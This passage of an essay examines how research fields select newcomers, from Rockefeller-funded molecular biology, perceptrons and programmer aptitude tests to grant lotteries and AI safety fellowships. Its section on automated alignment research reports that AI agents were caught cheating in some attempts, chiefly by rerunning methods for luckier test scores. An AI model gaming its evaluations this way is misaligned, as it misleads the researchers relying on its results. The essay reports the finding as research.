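Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute, warned at the time that Weaver's programme would tempt researchers into subjects for the sake of the grants. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who defended Weaver, admitted that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. But Kohler thinks concentration also did some good. Budget cuts in the Depression forced Weaver to drop side interests such as colloid chemistry, then a fashionable explanation of living matter, and left him with a coherent programme.

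The historian Lily Kay made a more political argument about the Rockefeller Foundation and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993). A description of the book in *Lily E Kay & Rockefeller Foundation* (2023) stresses private power's role in setting the scientific agenda. Kay's argument has some support in a 1934 report, quoted by Kohler, in which Weaver asked whether genetics could help to "breed, in the future, superior men".

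Historians disagree about how much the Rockefeller Foundation's money did to create molecular biology. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly" establishing the field. García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011) reports Pnina Abir-Am's opposing view that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in biology but did not directly bring about the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. García Deister agrees that steady funding from 1930 to 1960 does not show that the foundation mattered to what came next.

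Weaver himself wrote in 1936 that much of his support had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature, though he thought some projects would not have happened without it. To estimate what the recipients would have done without his support, a historian could compare them with scientists he turned down, especially those with similar proposals.

### Early artificial intelligence

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Its main rival was symbolic AI, in which researchers programmed computers to reason with explicit rules and symbols. From 1963 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for large computing and AI programmes at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. ARPA largely let the leaders of these laboratories decide how to spend the money, so a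 student who wanted a share had to join one of the laboratories. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* cites the recollections of Marvin Denicoff, a naval research official, on how much more ARPA spent on symbolic AI than his office spent on Rosenblatt.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks could not do. The simplest example is a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should switch on when exactly one input is 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. It therefore needs

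*w*₁ > *t*, *w*₂ > *t*, 0 ≤ *t* and *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

The first two conditions give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A network with another layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third switches on when the first does and the second does not. Researchers knew this in the 1960s but lacked a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron would lead nowhere, and for years most of the field treated that suspicion as a proven result.

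The sociologist Mikel Olazaran calls this the official history of the controversy. He argues that it became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself, with its own system for distributing money and authority. Specialists still disagreed about what the proofs meant. When neural networks returned in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history to fit. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) discusses the gap between the official history and the specialists' debate, but also repeats the claim that AI research stopped for fifteen years after the book. Symbolic AI in fact continued throughout the 1970s.

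Neural networks faced other obstacles besides funding. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they needed far more silicon than anyone could afford, while symbolic programs reused a small processor. If so, better funding in 1970 would have brought little practical success, although it might have produced the training methods sooner. Neural networks also lost their main advocate when Rosenblatt died in 1971.

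A change in who entered the field did not cause the decline either. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before he turned against them. The case is better evidence that a few well-funded laboratories can narrow research than that entry barriers do. The revival of neural networks, which now underlie every frontier model, came largely from outside those laboratories' main line of work. The physicist John Hopfield drew new attention to them in 1982, and a group of psychologists and computer scientists popularised an effective training method in 1986.

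### Commercial programming

Companies in the 1950s and 1960s needed programmers badly but did not know how to recognise a good one. In 1956 IBM advertised for people who liked music or chess, or had "a lively imagination", but found only two applicants new to programming (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2013). Employers turned to aptitude tests, which they could give to anyone. In 1967, 700,000 people took IBM's test, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks.

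The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2014) argues in *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* that such tests helped give a masculine image to an occupation that employers had first seen as women's work. The tests stressed mathematical puzzles, which favoured people who had taken mathematics at school, who were more often men. Yet there was little evidence that much commercial programming needed these skills. The answers also circulated in college fraternities and men's lodges, according to Stanford University's account of his research. Suppose that half of 100 men and half of 100 women can pass a test honestly, and that 20 of the other men get the answers from friends. Then 70 men and 50 women pass, and the men appear more able to the employer.

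Personality profiles were worse. The psychologists Dallis Perry and William Cannon surveyed 1,378 programmers for a large software company, then based their main analysis on 1,003 men who were satisfied with their jobs. The resulting profile described someone who liked puzzles and disliked dealing with people. It reflected job satisfaction rather than ability, and employers who used it would tend to hire more men like those already there.

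According to Ensmenger's *Making Programming Masculine*, *Cosmopolitan* reported in 1967 that more than 20,000 women worked as programmers and that there was room for 20,000 more. Women's share of computing professionals rose to 38% in 1987 and then fell, according to the student journal Confluence. The tests may have slowed the rise, and the stereotype may have contributed to the later fall, but the dates do not support the simple claim that the tests drove women out. The case also concerns an occupation rather than a research field, and while it is evidence about who got in, it does not show that different programmers would have written different software.

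### Comparing the cases

| Case | What entry required | Source of money | What lost ground | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage group | Some mathematics, three free weeks and word of the course | Several institutions, in small sums | Dormant phages | Taken up in Paris after about five years |
| Molecular biology | A project that applied physical methods | One leading foundation, then governments | Agriculture, earth science and older biochemistry | Other funders supported much of it |
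| Early AI | A place at a favoured laboratory | Mainly one defence agency | Neural networks | Revived after about 17 years |
| Programming | A good test score and the right personality | Thousands of employers | Women, and men who did not fit the profile | Women's share rose until 1987, then fell |

The phage group's narrow focus helped it grow quickly. Its members agreed to work on the same seven viruses, so researchers who had never met could build on one another's results, and newcomers could learn the methods in a short course. A field that wants to grow quickly therefore has a good reason to standardise, even though it will miss whatever its standard methods cannot detect.

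Delbrück and Weaver both welcomed newcomers from other disciplines but expected them to work in a particular way. After Delbrück moved to Caltech, his laboratory became the group's "Vatican", where disciples "took their orders", according to a memoir from the National Academies Press. AI safety fellowships could likewise admit philosophers and biologists and have them all run the same kind of experiment.

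Having many funders helps only if they judge differently. Lwoff could study lysogeny because his job in Paris did not depend on Delbrück, and neural network research survived among people who worked outside the leading AI laboratories. Programmers could apply to thousands of employers, but someone who did badly on one puzzle test would probably do badly on the next. AI safety programmes have also begun to share tests. Astra, for example, uses MATS's coding scores, so one bad result can count against an applicant at both programmes.

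### Why histories mislead

Historians mostly write about fields that succeeded. Mullins thought that most small groups of scientists have no effect on the course of science, yet he built his model on one of the most successful. Suppose 100 such groups start, 80 close-knit and 20 not, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. A historian who studies the ten successes will find that eight were close-knit and may conclude that close ties helped, although they made no difference.

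Participants also shape the historical record. Arun describes *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), a founding text on the subject, as a collection of essays in honour of Delbrück. People who left the group or never got into the course did not contribute to it.

The same problem affects neglected ideas. We remember lysogeny and neural networks because they turned out to be important. Ideas that were abandoned for good reasons attract little attention, and so do good ideas that nobody revived. The recovery times in the table therefore come only from ideas that recovered, and cannot show how long neglect usually lasts.

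The phage group and Weaver's programme also overlap, so they are not fully independent cases. Delbrück first came to America with Rockefeller money, one of the six students at his first course held a Rockefeller fellowship, and Caltech was central to both. A better study would start with a complete list made before anyone knew the results, such as Weaver's 39 projects and the proposals he rejected, and follow everything on it.

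### Where AI safety differs

None of the four fields depended on companies the way AI safety does. Phage researchers could find new viruses in sewage and study them cheaply; Cold Spring Harbor's entire income in 1945 was about $28,000. Weaver chose projects but, by Kohler's account, did not interfere in the research. An AI company can pay for a safety researcher's work, choose the topic, own the model she studies and decide whether she may publish. It also has a commercial interest in what she finds. If she leaves, she can work on openly available models, but she cannot take the company's frontier model with her the way Lwoff could keep his bacteria.

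AI safety researchers may also find it harder to show that a neglected idea was right. Phage researchers could count the clear spots that viruses left on a plate of bacteria, and neural network researchers won over sceptics when their networks performed well. But AI safety researchers may be unable to demonstrate a method for preventing a rare catastrophe before it is needed.

Many people in AI safety also think they have little time. The median guest in the February 2026 summit survey gave a 50% chance that AI could do most jobs by 2033. If a neglected idea took as long to recover as neural networks did, it would return ten years after that date. Having little time is a reason to concentrate research on fewer ideas, but it also makes a wrong choice harder to correct.

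The Rockefeller trustees faced a similar dilemma in 1934. One of them, Ernest Hopkins, complained that the foundation invested so much in the distant future that "civilization may never reach the future", and wanted much of its money to go to the study of crime. Fosdick kept the research programme. His decision looks wise now, partly because the collapse Hopkins feared did not come. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot assume that funders will again have decades to wait for results.

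## Trials of lower barriers

The clearest trial of a lower entry barrier comes from outside AI safety. In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its £10,000 Small Research Grants partly by lottery. Its fellows still check each application against a quality standard, which about 60% meet. A random draw decides which of these get funded. The Academy wanted to reduce its assessors' workload and the potential for bias.

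The number of applicants rose by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* gives separate figures for all non-white scholars after four rounds.

| Researchers | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
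|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| All non-white | 25% | 35% | 19% | 34% |

Most of the change came from who applied. Asian researchers' shares of applications and awards both rose by six percentage points. Non-white scholars as a group received a share of awards equal to 76% of their share of applications before the lottery and 97% afterwards. If they had still made up 25% of applicants, the higher ratio would have given them about 24% of awards. The change in selection therefore explains about five of the 15 extra points, and the change in who applied explains the other ten.

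*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compares the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes to check whether applications would have grown without the lottery. It estimates that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with the largest relative rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The comparison is imperfect because fellowships suit people at particular career stages, and Emond works for the Academy. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool could broaden the ideas in research, but they studied the applicants, not their proposals. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know what research the grants produced.

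If a lottery attracts more applicants but the number of grants stays the same, more people also miss out. With 70% more applicants, the average chance of success falls by about 41%.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, and New Zealand's Health Research Council uses lotteries for a special scheme, its Explorer Grants, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. A tie-break probably won't attract someone who expects to score badly, because it affects only people already close to winning.

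A fellowship could copy the British Academy's method. Suppose 230 of MATS's roughly 2,300 applicants in summer 2025 had met its standard and the 98 places had been assigned to them by a draw. Each would have had a 43% chance, and someone who met the standard in three such rounds would have had an 81% chance of at least one offer. If the programme instead ranks people partly by their referees, Joseph, the programmer in Kampala, could narrowly miss every time because of his referees. A draw would also create two groups that differ only by luck, so the programme could measure how much a fellowship changes careers.

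But mentors need fellows who suit their projects, so each mentor could list several acceptable candidates, and fellows could be drawn at random from that list. The lottery would still not help Joseph if the quality standard required a well-known referee, or if he could not leave his family for ten weeks.

### Free courses and remote programmes

BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR let people start without moving to a hub. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide on a web forum, recommends taking them in that order. BlueDot's two introductory courses last five and six days. People working through ARENA's online material at home can join study groups. SPAR's part-time remote projects have had more than 400 participants.

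The guide gives no completion or employment rates for any of the three. Even a high employment rate might only reflect the determination of people who finish a course in their spare time.

Free material helps people learn, but it may not help them compete with people who have contacts. Suppose 100 people are qualified for 50 places, and 20 of them know a gatekeeper. If the gatekeepers take everyone they know first, 30 places remain for strangers. If free courses then raise the number of qualified people to 300, of whom 60 know a gatekeeper, the gatekeepers can fill all 50 places with people they know. Real gatekeepers are less extreme, but the example shows why free courses work better alongside fairer selection or more places. According to the guide, many mentors also now expect fellows to know ARENA's material, so material that was meant to help people has partly become a requirement.

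Unlike a free course, SPAR gives participants a researcher who has seen their work, which is probably worth more to Joseph than another certificate. But according to the guide, most people will likely need several part-time projects to get a strong result, and three projects of three months each would take nine months of evenings. Anecdotal evidence in the guide suggests that the typical person admitted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference, or the equivalent. Career-change grants from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot can replace some of those evenings with paid time.

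Some remote programmes bring back a financial barrier. Algoverse runs a free AI safety fellowship with philanthropic money but charges for its main research programme. One reader put the fee at about $3,000 and worried that the programme sells research credentials. Its founder replied that it offers scholarships and has helped students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia who had no access to a university laboratory. If employers come to share the reader's worry, they may give less weight to papers by unknown authors, including those who paid nothing.

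### Trial tasks, evaluations and shared lists

Work tests are already common in AI safety, and at least one programme lets anyone take one. Apart, which organises research hackathons, invites 5% to 20% of the projects from a three-day online event to a further stage of four to six weeks. About 40% of the people in that stage then join its part-time fellowship. Overall, 2% to 8% of entries lead to a fellowship, which is about as selective as many paid programmes, but Apart first sees a piece of work rather than a list of referees. However, participants are unpaid, so the hackathon is less suited to people who work weekends or care for children.

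Small paid tasks for job applicants are still mostly a proposal. The money would be a minor cost. An employer that paid 100 candidates $200 each would spend $20,000, a sixth of a $120,000 salary. But if a senior researcher needed an hour to judge each submission, judging all 100 would take her two and a half working weeks. Automatic marking would save that time, though it works better for code than for a new research agenda.

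Standard evaluations by mentors are another proposal, from people MATS interviewed. They could become as uninformative as academic references if every mentor calls every fellow excellent. Programmes could limit this by telling employers how each mentor usually scores people.

Some programmes have begun to help the strong applicants they reject. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop at its own expense, adds them to lists of promising candidates and gives them $400 towards advice on applications. SPAR sends a special letter to the top 10% of the applicants it rejects. One applicant whom MATS rejected at a late stage received long, personal comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model.

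A shared database of rejected applicants was still in development in September 2026. Programmes may not trust one another's judgement, and privacy law may limit what they can share. A database that recorded low scores could also spread one programme's mistake to all the others. Listing only applicants who were narrowly rejected and who consent would avoid most of that danger.

A small team working with the funding platform Manifund is building a public database of people and projects that need money. It announced a first round of $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects. The team plans to publish all applications, reviews and decisions. Joseph could then reach donors he has never met, and a careful reviewer without contacts could build a public track record. But publishing rejections may deter people whose employers don't know they want to leave, and donors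 may copy the best-known reviewers.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents could lower another barrier, the experience people need to do useful research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour per method and shared their results.

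If a method raises a model's score on a test from *b* to *s*, and a perfect score is 1, it closes this fraction of the gap:

(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

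Chen's team paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for the same tests. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But new agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

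Each of these agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If each agent also needed a rented chip at $3 an hour, five agents would cost $35 an hour, or about $220 for 6.4 hours and $1,700 for the full 48. A MATS fellow could pay for four full searches from a month's computing budget, but Joseph would have to pay for one from his salary. Agents therefore make his lack of money a bigger problem, even though his lack of experience matters less.

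Agents also compete with newcomers for work, since an employer who needs someone to test known methods may prefer an agent at $4 an hour to a new member of staff. In the most ambitious experiment, an agent trained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, which no outsider could access. The trained model scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, close to the 72% of the version that Anthropic released.

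People still had to choose the faults and build reliable tests for them. Much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on these vaguer problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even with clear tests, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of it was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which a beginner might mistake for progress.

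Agents may also make research more uniform unless they are asked for variety. Because they followed the dominant literature, 98% of their methods for excessive agreement and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same basic approach. When Chen's team accepted only methods that another model considered novel, the winning methods' novelty scores rose from about 40 to 65 out of 100. The researchers' ideas for these two faults also scored about 40, so they were no more original than the agents' default methods. The more novel method generalised much better for power-seeking but worse for excessive agreement.

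### AI as a judge of proposals

Gatekeepers with thousands of applications to read could give some of the work to a model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined how well models judge research, which first required measuring how well experts agree. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written proposals. At first, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

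The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Across all their judgements, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was still only 49%. It reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident in. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score, and estimated agreement on these is 77%.

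This is a good argument for lotteries, because if experts barely agree about most pairs of proposals, drawing lots among the acceptable ones loses little. However, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the same model wrote the proposals, which may have made them similar. Gatekeepers who interview people for an hour may agree more often.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the final pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. But with only 92 pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% could come from guessing.

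A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One author agreed that a fairer conclusion was that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Models might improve if they could also debate, but some of their errors would be hard to defend to an applicant. For example, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated confidence in its choice by up to 25 percentage points.

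Models also tend to approve too many unsound proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models with ordinary instructions approved about 65% of the proposals that experts considered unsound and 91% of the sound ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposals were sound, a model with those error rates would approve 182 of them along with 520 unsound ones, and a person would still have to read about 700. With stricter instructions, models rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals but also rejected more of the sound ones.

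The researchers who set the standard for TASTE came from MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. A programme using a model that matched their preferences perfectly would judge every application by one community's taste, and could reject the same unfamiliar ideas more consistently than its staff do now.

### If supervisors are the limit

Someone who thinks the shortage of supervisors is the real limit can accept all these results and still expect little from easier admission. If supervisors can take 300 people a year, a lottery changes which 300 they take but not how many. Free courses and career grants then mainly increase the number of people waiting for a place.

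The objection is strongest against remedies that only add applicants, and much weaker against those that change how programmes choose among them, such as lotteries, automatically marked tests and hiding applicants' names. These can give Joseph a fair chance at one of the 300 places without taking more of anyone's time. Trial tasks that senior researchers must mark are harder to justify, unless they replace interviews that take just as long.

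Other remedies help each supervisor support more people. Study groups let beginners answer one another's questions, and agents can find errors in code before a mentor sees it. If this let each supervisor take four people instead of three, the 300 places would become 400. But employers might instead use agents to avoid hiring juniors, as some employers MATS interviewed expected to do.

Recruiting more supervisors would ease the shortage most directly. Remote programmes can recruit them outside the hubs, and Anthropic's paid placements for professors and experienced engineers may produce supervisors faster than a fellowship for beginners. New supervisors could also broaden research more than new fellows could, because supervisors choose the questions their fellows work on.
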